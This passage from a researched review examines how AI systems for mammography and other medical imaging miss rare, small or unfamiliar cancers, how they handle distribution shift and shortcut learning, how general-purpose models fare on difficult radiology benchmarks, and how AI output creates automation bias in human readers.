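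Hologic (2026), announcing the same research with slightly different case numbers, says the software located "close to 90%" of the lobular cancers. The company acknowledges that the gain is a theoretical upper bound. Radiologists would achieve it only if they acted on every correct mark. The study did not measure how many false marks they would have to dismiss.

| Study | Software | Lobular cancers | Found by the software alone | Maker's involvement |
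|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arce and colleagues | cmAssist | 153 | 80% | None declared |
| Brown-Mulry and colleagues | Lunit INSIGHT DBT | 100 | 82% | Funding and three authors |
| Massachusetts General, reported by Hall | Genius AI Detection 2.0 | 224 | About 80% | Hologic publicised the results |

At Emory, the software found 86% of ductal cancers, the most common invasive type, and its detection rate for lobular cancers was only four percentage points lower. With 100 lobular cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Another Massachusetts General study, of 7,500 examinations, also found Hologic's software less likely to flag lobular cancers and slow-growing, low-grade ones, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Mammography Technology Helps Flag Breast Cancer Cases Initially Interpreted as Negative* (2025).

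Lobular cancers are hard for radiologists to detect too, and in some studies AI detected more of them. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added Transpara to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in Germany. The software found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average reader found 7. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports a similar difference in women who developed cancer in their other breast. Of 17 lobular cancers that AI or radiologists found on the mammograms, AI found 16 and radiologists 9.

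Neither comparison counts cancers that everyone missed. In the German study, the software also sent 1,223 examinations to the consensus conference, while the average reader sent 887. A reader who flags more examinations will usually find more cancers, but the difference on lobular cancer is still large. AI may well miss lobular cancers more often than ductal ones and still find more lobular cancers than a single radiologist does.

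### Where AI and readers disagree

Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, studied cancers on which AI and radiologists had disagreed. They ran Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 1,829 mammograms that radiologists had read for earlier studies. They ended up with 15 cancers that the AI missed but at least one radiologist had flagged, and 11 that the AI flagged but at least one radiologist had missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 cancers without knowing which group each was in.

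The AI-missed cancers had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the human-missed ones. Radiologists saw suspicious calcifications about half as often in the AI-missed group. Van Winkel and colleagues think human readers mostly failed to notice the cancers they missed, whereas the AI more often scored a lesion too low. The evidence is slim because the fourteen radiologists agreed poorly with one another and 10 of the 11 human-missed cancers came from a single collection of images in Padua.

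In the German study, however, Transpara found 36 of 39 invasive cancers that measured 1 cm or less, while the average reader found 28. Small tumours can make up most of an AI system's misses even when the system finds more of them than a person does.

Lehnen and colleagues also list the 13 cancers that Transpara missed and a reader caught. Eight scored 9 out of 10, just below the study's threshold of 10. One case scored 10, but because of a spot in the healthy breast. The other four scored between 2 and 7, and three of these were triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential because AI may miss such cancers. But the software found 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, only two fewer than the average reader. In the Korean study, the miss rate for triple-negative cancers was close to the average for all cancers.

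Radiologists and AI also miss many of the same cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI acted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. The radiologists missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of those. Some of the radiologists could see the AI's marks, so the AI's influence on them may explain part of the overlap.

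Different AI products do not always miss the same cancers, and updates can change which ones a product misses, so a list of weaknesses applies to one version of one product. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* compared two models on images taken years before diagnosis. Of the 61 later cancers that at least one model picked out, both picked out only 29. Half of the 18 that only the second model picked out were spiculated masses, and none appeared as calcifications alone. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025) found that Transpara 1.7.1 missed 2 of 39 cancers at Mount Sinai in New York, and that version 2.1.0 detected one of those two.

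### Conflicting results on architectural distortion

Architectural distortion is uncommon and hard to see, and the Korean team lists it among the reasons AI misses cancers. But the team reported 12 misses without saying how many cancers with distortion the software found, so the figure is not a miss rate. Miss rates vary widely among the studies that report them.

In Hong Kong, Yu, Young and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 414 cancers in patients with symptoms (*Artificial intelligence–based computer-aided diagnosis for breast cancer detection on digital mammography*, 2024).

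| Study | Cancers with distortion | Found by AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arce and colleagues | 22, all lobular | 55% | 80% of all lobular tumours |
| Brown-Mulry and colleagues | 214 | 83% | 73% of all cancers |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 36 | 92% | 67% for the average reader |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | 100% | 92% of all cancers |

The studies used different software and defined "distortion" differently. The German team's definition included tumours with spiculated edges, which are among the easier to recognise, and cancers that showed a mass as well as a distortion. The Florida tumours were all lobular, so their distortions may have been especially slight. Scoring also differed, because in Florida the software had to mark the right place, while at Emory a high score anywhere in the examination counted.

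The Emory results also suggest that rarity can make an AI system flag too many examinations. Among examinations with abnormalities that biopsy showed to be benign, the software flagged 42% of those with distortion, compared with 16–21% of those with a mass, an asymmetry or calcifications. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suspect that because distortion is rare and unusually likely to mean cancer, the software learned to treat it as a strong warning sign.

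### Interval cancers that AI flags in hindsight

After a woman is diagnosed with an interval cancer, researchers can run AI on her earlier mammogram to see whether it would have helped. Manisha Bahl and colleagues at Massachusetts General did this for 224 women whose tomosynthesis examinations radiologists had read as negative. Lunit's software correctly marked the cancer's location in 73 of them (32.6%), according to RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*.

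Bahl's team required the software's mark to be in the right place because a high score for the whole examination can come from a harmless spot elsewhere. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara on examinations from a Norwegian trial. Of 46 interval cancers, 27 had a score of at least 8 out of 10, but in 11 of those 27 the software's highest-scoring mark was in the wrong place.

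| Study | Software | Interval cancers | High score | Right place marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Mulry and colleagues | Lunit INSIGHT DBT | 105 | 31% | Not reported |
| Bahl's team, reported by RSNA | Lunit INSIGHT DBT | 224 | Not reported | 33% |
| Bahl's team, reported by Imaging Technology News | Genius AI Detection 2.0 | 100 | Not reported | 32% |
| Moshina and colleagues | Transpara 2.1.0 | 46 | 59% | 35% |

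The three products gave similar results, each correctly marking about a third of interval cancers on the earlier images. AI might prevent fewer than that, because a radiologist would still have to accept the mark. In Norway, three radiologists reviewed the earlier images and judged how visible each cancer had been. The software had correctly marked 10 cancers, or 22% of the total, that were obvious or showed subtle signs that might have led to a recall. It had also correctly marked one of the 19 cancers with nothing suspicious on the earlier images.

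Even 22% may be too high, because the Norwegian reviewers knew where each tumour had later appeared. Reviewers in England start without that information, and they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases.

An American study of 148 interval cancers, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), also found that AI's performance depended on how visible the cancer was. AI gave a high score to 90% of the examinations in which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Across the types of interval cancer that were visible on the earlier mammogram, it marked the correct location in 35–68% of cases.

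The interval cancers that Lunit's software located in Bahl's study tended to be larger than those it missed, and more of them had spread to the lymph nodes. This fits the Korean finding that AI does better on advanced disease. Finding such a cancer a year sooner could matter a great deal to the patient, but these tumours were probably already substantial at screening. In the same study, the software also wrongly flagged about 14% of the examinations that radiologists had correctly cleared.

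AI occasionally finds a cancer that radiologists cannot see on the mammogram. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes 40 such cancers that the software flagged, 28 of them in extremely dense breasts. Yu and colleagues put the total number of such cancers at 128, so the software still missed most of them.

### How little is known about rare types

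About a quarter of breast cancers are what pathologists call special types, according to the review *Special Types of Breast Cancer*. Lobular cancer is the most common of these, and most of the others are rare. Mucinous cancer, whose cells produce mucus, makes up 2–3% of breast cancers, according to *Rare Histological Types of Breast Cancer*. *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence* (Mansour, Soliman and colleagues, 2022) covered 2,169 cancers in dense breasts in Egypt, including 52 mucinous, 47 papillary, 10 tubular, 7 medullary and 1 metaplastic. Lunit's software found 88% of all the cancers, but the study does not report what share of each type it found.

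The few results by cancer type are inconsistent. In Hong Kong, the software missed 2 of 6 papillary cancers but none of 15 mucinous cancers, a type the Emory team had listed among those with more misses. Transpara's 13 misses in Germany included one tubular and one metaplastic cancer. In the study of second breast cancers, AI found all 11 cancers classed as "other invasive subtypes", and radiologists found 10. One of the 40 cancers that only AI detected was an adenoid cystic carcinoma, a very rare type.

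Counts this small leave the true miss rate very uncertain. If a system misses none of 15 cancers of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be about 20%. If it misses 2 of 6, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

If a system misses 14% of all cancers, researchers would need about 60 cancers of one type to have an 80% chance of noticing that it misses that type twice as often. To get 60 mucinous cancers, they would have to collect about 2,400 breast cancers. If tubular cancers make up 0.5% of breast cancers, as seen in Egypt, getting 60 of them would take about 12,000 breast cancers, more than half the number that screening in England finds in a year.

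Studies often exclude the rarest tumours before the analysis begins. Brown-Mulry and colleagues and Mathur and colleagues both excluded lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that can appear in the breast. Lehnen and colleagues excluded a lung cancer that had spread to the breast. These exclusions make sense in a study of breast cancer, but a woman with one of these tumours would still want screening to find it.

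The claim that AI fails on rare cancers is therefore plausible but unproven, and any such weakness may not be unique to AI. In the Egyptian study, radiologists using both mammograms and ultrasound judged 28 cancers to be benign or normal. Eleven of these were mucinous, papillary or other uncommon types, which made up only about 6% of all cancers in the study.

There is better evidence that AI can score even a conspicuous tumour too low because of its size or position. Yu and colleagues measured 158 cancers that appeared as masses without calcifications. Tumours that filled at least 30% of the breast had an average AI score of 54 out of 100, compared with 87 for smaller ones. Tumours touching the chest wall averaged 66, compared with 89 for those 1 cm away. Many of the cancers missed in the Korean data were in the same region, in the fat behind the glandular tissue.

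Too few training examples could explain both patterns, since most tumours found at screening are small and lie in glandular tissue. Another possible explanation for the tumours at the chest wall is that the mammogram shows only part of them. In Hong Kong, where the threshold was 30, low scores for large tumours seldom led to misses. The software missed two of 105 tumours larger than 3 cm, though another 23 scored 90 or lower.

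## When the patient or disease is new to the system

Tumours that fill a third of the breast are uncommon, but a training set with thousands of cancers probably contains a few. Other kinds of patient and disease may be missing from it. An AI system will still score those patients' images, because a score is the only output it can produce.

### How software scores an unfamiliar image

A neural network first converts an image into a list of numbers. To get a score, it multiplies each number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. With the usual formula, a total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, 5 becomes 0.993, and −5 becomes 0.007.

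No step in this calculation checks whether the image resembles the training data. The total depends on how far the image is from the boundary between cancer and normal tissue, and an unfamiliar image can be far from that boundary on either side. If a mammography program accepted a photograph of a dog, it might give the photograph a score of 0.007 or 0.993.

In screening, low scores are the dangerous ones because they can lead to a missed cancer. The software can give the same low score to a mammogram that closely resembles those of thousands of healthy breasts and to one that shows a tumour with none of the features the software links to cancer.

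Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data a system later receives. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that standard training assumes both come from the same distribution, which is rarely true in practice. They also distinguish robustness from accuracy, since a model that performs equally badly on old and new data is robust but not useful.

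A medical image can differ from the AI's training data because of the machine, the patient or the disease. A new scanner changes every image a clinic produces, even if the patients are the same. A woman who has had a breast removed may differ from everyone in the training data, even if her cancer is ordinary. A new disease can appear in a typical patient on a familiar machine. A clinic can plan for the new scanner and learn about the surgery from the woman's records, but it does not know in advance who has the new disease.

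### New machines and new hospitals

Mammography machines adjust the contrast and sharpness of each image before anyone sees it, so a software update can change how the same breast looks. If an update lowers every AI score by the same amount, the ranking of the cases and the AUC stay the same, but fewer cancers reach the threshold. The drop in sensitivity at Emory University fits this pattern, though differences between the patients could also explain it.

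Adding training images from elsewhere can make a model worse at recognising some diseases. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) describes a chest X-ray model that got considerably worse at recognising four of nine diseases in images from its original source after researchers added a large public collection to its training set. The new images outnumbered the original ones, came from much older patients and had labels that a computer program had extracted from written reports. Training another model on images in which doctors had marked the diseased area worked better, and improved results at outside hospitals.

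Some newer systems perform almost as well at outside centres as they do in internal testing. DAMO RADAR, developed by China's Alibaba and a hospital in Zhejiang, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. Its average AUC was 0.913 in internal testing and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system's publication in *Science*. The two averages don't cover quite the same conditions, because each outside centre had cases of only 68 to 136 of the 146.

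### Patients outside the usual validation studies

Women who have had one breast removed can develop a second cancer in the other, so doctors keep screening it with mammograms. Most AI systems learned from images of both breasts, so Jung Min Chang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital ran a simulation to see whether a commercial system worked on images of only one. They then tested it on mammograms from 4,184 women who had had a mastectomy. RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* describes their 2025 study as the first evaluation of AI on its own in this group.

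The AI found 73 of the 111 cancers (65.8%), and radiologists found 61 (55.0%). But the AI's specificity was 91.5%, compared with 98.1% for the radiologists. That means roughly 346 false alarms instead of 77, or about 22 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed some of the cancers, so these figures do not prove that the AI is better at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer. Chang attributes the AI's limitations partly to how most systems analyse each image in isolation, while radiologists compare views and earlier mammograms.

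The AI found 16 cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 4 that the AI missed. Both missed the other 34. Many of the women had dense breasts, and Chang says that in practice doctors find many such cancers with ultrasound. The missed cancers may therefore have been faint and hard to see, whether or not the software's training data included similar patients.

The effect of unfamiliar cases is clearer in research on pregnant and breastfeeding women. *Can Breast Ultrasound AI Offer Comparable Sensitivity to Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of Koios DS, an ultrasound program, on 639 findings in 504 women. The program recommended a biopsy for 37.1% of the benign findings, and radiologists for 21%. Its training data had not included fluid collections or skin lesions. When the researchers excluded these and galactoceles (milk-filled cysts), the program's rate fell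 to 27.4%.

The radiologists' rate rose to 23.8% after the same change, which suggests they had recognised most of the excluded lesions as harmless. Most of the gap between the program and the radiologists therefore came from types of lesion that are common in these women and largely absent from the training data. Only five of the 639 findings were cancer, and the program and the radiologists each caught four, so the study provides almost no evidence about missed cancers.

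Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara before introducing it, because many of its patients had already had breast cancer or were at high risk. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that, of 200 cancers radiologists had found at screening, the software rated 73% high risk and 19% intermediate, but marked the right place in only about 80% of the 200. Of another 200 cancers that radiologists had not flagged at screening, it rated 36% high risk. These figures don't show how much earlier treatment affected the software's performance, because the patients included both women with treated breasts and women at high risk for other reasons.

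Software can also behave differently in groups that are probably rare in its training data. Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University ran an AI system on tomosynthesis examinations from 4,855 women who stayed free of cancer for two years. According to RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), false alarms were more likely in Black women and less likely in Asian women than in white women. They were also more likely at ages 71–80 and less likely at 41–50 than at 51–60. The software gave one 59-year-old Black woman a score of 96 because of harmless calcium in her blood vessels.

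If the younger and Asian women had fewer false alarms simply because the software gives them lower scores, it may also miss more of their cancers. A study of healthy women cannot detect missed cancers.

Women with implants and men pose similar problems. Screening programmes do not routinely invite men, so a system trained only on screening mammograms has no images of male breasts to learn from. An implant blocks X-rays and hides some of the breast tissue. Mammographers usually take extra views with the implant pushed back, so there are more images and they look different. Good performance on patients who have had a mastectomy is little evidence of how well a system will perform on either group.

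### COVID-19 chest X-rays

When COVID-19 appeared, no existing chest X-ray program had it as a possible output. A program for detecting pneumonia might have given an infected patient a high or low score, but it could not have flagged the disease as new. Developers rushed to build systems that could detect COVID-19. Alibaba's researchers produced one for CT scans within two weeks in early 2020, and it later analysed more than 800,000 scans at nearly 600 medical institutions, according to 新智元.

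Many research groups also claimed that their models could detect COVID-19 on ordinary X-rays with very high accuracy. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) argues that these models relied on shortcuts and would do very poorly on new data. Images of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers combined them with older X-rays from other collections. The COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, while many of the comparison images came from young children, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

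*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that a neural network could work out a patient's age group, sex or body mass index from a single chest X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.90. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) mentions the patient's position as another cue in COVID-19 images. Very ill people often have their X-ray taken in bed, while healthier patients stand.

Developers usually test a system on images set aside from the same collection, where the shortcut still works. Suppose every COVID-19 image comes from hospital A and every other image from hospital B. A program that recognises hospital A's machine will have an AUC of 1 on the test images. At hospital C, where the same machine scans infected and healthy patients, its AUC will fall to 0.5, the same as guessing. Real systems probably learned some signs of the disease as well, so their AUC at an outside hospital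 should fall between the two. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* showed the same effect with chest drains in two large collections, where performance dropped once the researchers left out images with drains.

Researchers can limit the damage if they have better data on a related disease. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* first trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without the misleading pattern, then froze nearly all of it and trained only the last layer, with a few thousand adjustable settings, to detect heart failure on data with the pattern. This made the network much less able to learn the shortcut, and the method worked surprisingly well. It depends on the new disease showing up in features the network already extracts.

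The same mistake can happen in mammography. If a developer takes cancers from a specialist hospital and normal examinations from a screening clinic, the software can learn to tell the two places apart.

### Detecting that an image is unfamiliar

A separate program can check whether an image resembles the training data before anyone relies on the AI's score. A clinic that plans to use deferral needs this check because, without it, no one would review an unfamiliar cancer that the AI confidently scored low.

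One method measures distance. The program takes the list of numbers that the network produces for an image, z, and compares it with the average list for the training images, μ:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each number varies in the training data and which numbers rise and fall together. The formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures differences relative to that variation. If the numbers vary independently, it works like Pythagoras's theorem, so an image 3 standard deviations from the average on one number and 4 on another has a distance of 5. Images beyond a chosen distance go to a person.

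The weakness is that training shaped the numbers in z to separate the diseases in the training data, so they may barely change when an image shows something else. An image of a small, unusual tumour in an otherwise typical breast could have a very ordinary z.

Another method is to train several networks, say five, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their scores. The scores tend to be close on familiar images because all the networks learned the right answers to similar ones. Nothing in training made the scores match on unfamiliar images, so a wide spread is a warning that an image may be unfamiliar. But if the networks all learned the same shortcut, their scores will be close even when they are wrong.

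Even products from different companies can make the same mistakes. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI assistants 32 difficult, mostly orthopaedic cases from real patients. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the assistants chose the same wrong answer. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture. In these cases, the assistants' agreement would have falsely reassured a doctor.

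In the remaining method, reconstruction, a program learns to redraw normal images. Given a new image, it produces the closest normal version it can. Subtracting that version from the original should leave only the abnormality, but this fails if the program redraws the tumour too. That may be why programs with blurry reconstructions have sometimes located abnormalities better than sharper ones, as the review *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* (2024) notes. The review also says that researchers have traditionally tested these methods on tumours and multiple sclerosis in one type of brain scan. Success there may not carry over to other diseases.

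Test results depend heavily on what the detector has to find. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) tested a detector meant for radiotherapy planning. On pelvic MRI scans from patients, it had an AUC of 0.95 and found 90.9% of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5% of normal scans. It detected hip implants and the devices that deliver radiation inside the body. On brain scans, its AUC was only 0.81. Metal hardware changes an image far more than most diseases do, so detectors of this kind may catch unusual-looking images more reliably than they catch unusual illnesses.

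A 5% false-alarm rate would be tolerable in breast screening if a false alarm only meant that a radiologist read the mammogram. For every 10,000 women screened, radiologists would read about 500 normal mammograms unnecessarily. Missed anomalies are a more serious problem. Even on the pelvic scans, where it did well, the detector missed about one in eleven.

NOVA, a collection of 906 brain MRI cases covering 281 rare conditions, is a harder test. Radiologists marked 1,068 abnormal regions on the scans. *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text, found 397 of them (37%). It also wrongly marked 525 places as abnormal. On the paper's own collection, which includes strokes and brain tumours, the same model found 55% of the abnormal regions.

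Add-on methods help some models and not others. *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested one on NOVA, using a measure that rewards correct marks and penalises false ones. The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 36.4% to 43.5%, but lowered that of a newer, larger model in the same family from 36.3% to 31.8%.

### General-purpose models on difficult cases

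A mammography program can only score images for the diseases its developers chose. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learned from a wide range of text and images and can answer in words. In principle, they could name a disease shown in an image even if their training data included only written descriptions of it.

AI models have quickly improved at diagnosing difficult cases. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of 50 such cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025, the best model diagnosed 30% of them correctly, compared with 45% for radiologists in training and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%, or 57% on average when run with more computing time.

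RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and also tests whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists, so much of the gap in scores came from confident mistakes. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Companies have released newer models since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

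The ClinEdge results look worse. The best assistants passed 8 of the 32 cases, all seven assistants failed the same 11, and they expressed no doubt in their wrong answers. But doctors had picked each case because it contained something they expected to mislead an AI, and an answer with the right diagnosis could still fail because of its treatment plan. Sharma and colleagues say a surgical trainee should be able to handle such cases, but they give no trainee scores.

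AI models can have trouble identifying rare diseases from images alone. In *GAZE*, Alim, Alim and Chalcroft (2026) gave several models brain scans from NOVA without the patients' histories, and let them zoom in, adjust the contrast and search the medical literature. With these tools, Gemini 3 Flash named the right disease in 34.9% of cases. The same model scored 76.6 out of 100 for diagnosis in *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which drew questions on 403 rare diseases from published case reports and included the patient's history as well as the images.

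Reading the image seems to be a large part of the difficulty. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, named 16.9% of the NOVA diseases from the scans but 33.4% when Alim and colleagues gave it an expert's description of the scans. The tools also helped far more with finding abnormalities than with naming them. The share of cases in which the marked area overlapped reasonably well with the true one rose from 17% to 58% for the rarest conditions and from 25% to 68% for the more common ones, so results for the rarest conditions were still worse.

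The table also includes *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026), which compared older models with specialists on multiple-choice questions about brain and spine images.

| Test | Material | Best general-purpose result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE, first version (Datta and colleagues) | 50 difficult cases | 57% | Radiologists 83%, trainees 45% |
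| RadLE 2.0 (The Decoder) | 200 difficult cases | 758 of 2,000 points | Radiologists 988.7 points |
| Neuroradiology questions (*Item-Level Evaluation*) | 106 questions | About 70% | Specialists 91.5% |
| ClinEdge (Sharma and colleagues) | 32 cases chosen to mislead AI | 25% | Not reported |
| NOVA (Alim and colleagues) | 906 scans of rare brain diseases | 34.9% | Not reported |
| MMRareBench, diagnosis (Ning and colleagues) | Case reports of 403 rare diseases | 76.6 of 100 | Not reported |

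Specialists also struggle with difficult cases. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists read 80 chest X-rays that the researchers had selected using the answers of four AI systems. The radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%, and often disagreed with one another. A low AI score on a difficult test is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same test.

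### Whether broad training narrows the gap

Some direct evidence suggests that breadth helps with rare conditions. *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging* (Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues, 2026) used 1.35 million images from three types of scan, covering 165 conditions. Its system combines a specialist network for each type of scan with a generalist network that learns from all of them. It could detect six uncommon conditions on which every competing design scored zero. The training data included examples of those conditions, so they were rare but not novel.

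Ning and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did better than models adapted for medicine. The best medical model scored 52.0 for diagnosis. Much of the difference is due to size, because the medical models were far smaller. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, scored slightly higher on diagnosis than a general-purpose model of the same size (49.8 compared with 46.9), but much lower on combining evidence from several images (8.7 compared with 21.2). Ning and colleagues suspect that medical training on common conditions had weakened this more general ability.

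A specialist model trained on enough data can outperform a general-purpose one. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from one American health system. Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points across 17 sets of questions, which included scans from 21 countries. The gap was larger on children's scans, where Neuro-VL scored 89.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%.

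Neuro-VL was also much harder to mislead. When the question included a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.4's success rate on brain tumours and strokes fell from 99.6% to 44.5%, while Neuro-VL's fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. Zhao and colleagues had trained Neuro-VL on examples of correcting false assumptions, so its smaller drop may reflect that training more than its knowledge of brain scans. The difference could matter for a patient with an unfamiliar disease, because the doctor's first guess is more likely to be wrong.

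Neuro-VL specialises only in that it covers one part of the body. Its training data spans tumours, strokes, infections, injuries and much else, so its success also supports broad training, provided that the breadth comes from medical images. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of a competing product, similarly argues that general-purpose models fail on complex cases because they lack detailed radiological knowledge.

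DAMO RADAR is similarly broad, and its developers compared it with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals in a reading test. Its average accuracy was higher than that of all but three of them, who were senior radiologists, 新智元 reports. It also had an AUC of 0.904 for 17 conditions on 27,267 emergency scans, a setting for which it had no special training. An average over so many conditions can hide poor results on the uncommon ones. The test also covered only conditions on the developers' list, whereas a radiologist who sees something that is on no list can describe it and order more tests.

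## What wrong or missing advice does to the reader

The main safety argument for advisory use is that a person still looks at every mammogram and can find a cancer the AI misses. In the experiment that tested this most directly, experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed with its output on the screen than without it.

Automation bias can lead a reader to recall a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, or to clear a woman with cancer because it marked nothing. The second error matters more for rare and novel cancers, because the software may score them too low.

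### The Nottingham eye-tracking experiment

Researchers at the University of Nottingham asked 10 readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms while a camera followed their eyes (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). The readers first worked alone. Six weeks later they read the same 60 cases with Lunit's software, which marked every spot it scored 10 or more out of 100.

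The team chose cases on which the software often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

| Cases | Measure | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader working alone found 10 of the 14 cancers the AI missed and correctly cleared three of the 14 healthy women. With the AI, the reader found only five or six of those cancers but correctly cleared five or six of the healthy women.

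The improvement on false alarms is surprising, because a false mark ought to make a reader more suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, and two did with the AI. A low score next to a spot that already worried them may have reassured them. If so, both results could have occurred because the readers became less willing to recall any woman, whether or not she had cancer.

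The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the software had not highlighted the right area. But the difference is about one pause every 30 seconds, which seems too small to explain four or five lost cancers out of 14. Readers probably also looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them. On the false alarms, pauses were slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56), which Taib and colleagues interpret as a quicker, more superficial check of the marks.

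Examinations with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and those with four or more took 34. Some of that difference may be due to the images being harder to read.

The experiment was small, and each cancer in the key group accounts for 7 percentage points. It tested one product, included only six healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, and used readers with little practice with AI. All the readers worked alone first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have affected the results. The cases were also unusually difficult. Readers working alone would have recalled about four in five of the healthy women with false marks, a rate no screening programme could tolerate. The fall from 71% to 39% is good evidence that the effect exists among experienced readers, but a poor estimate of its size in a clinic.

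### How much experience protects a reader

In an earlier experiment, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had chosen the advice themselves (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). It was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group of radiologists.

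| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group chose the right category less than half the time when the advice was wrong. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion. Some of the mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to read. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because a radiologist who chooses category 4 instead of 5 still sends the woman for a biopsy.

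Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against missing marks. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern when the AI marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

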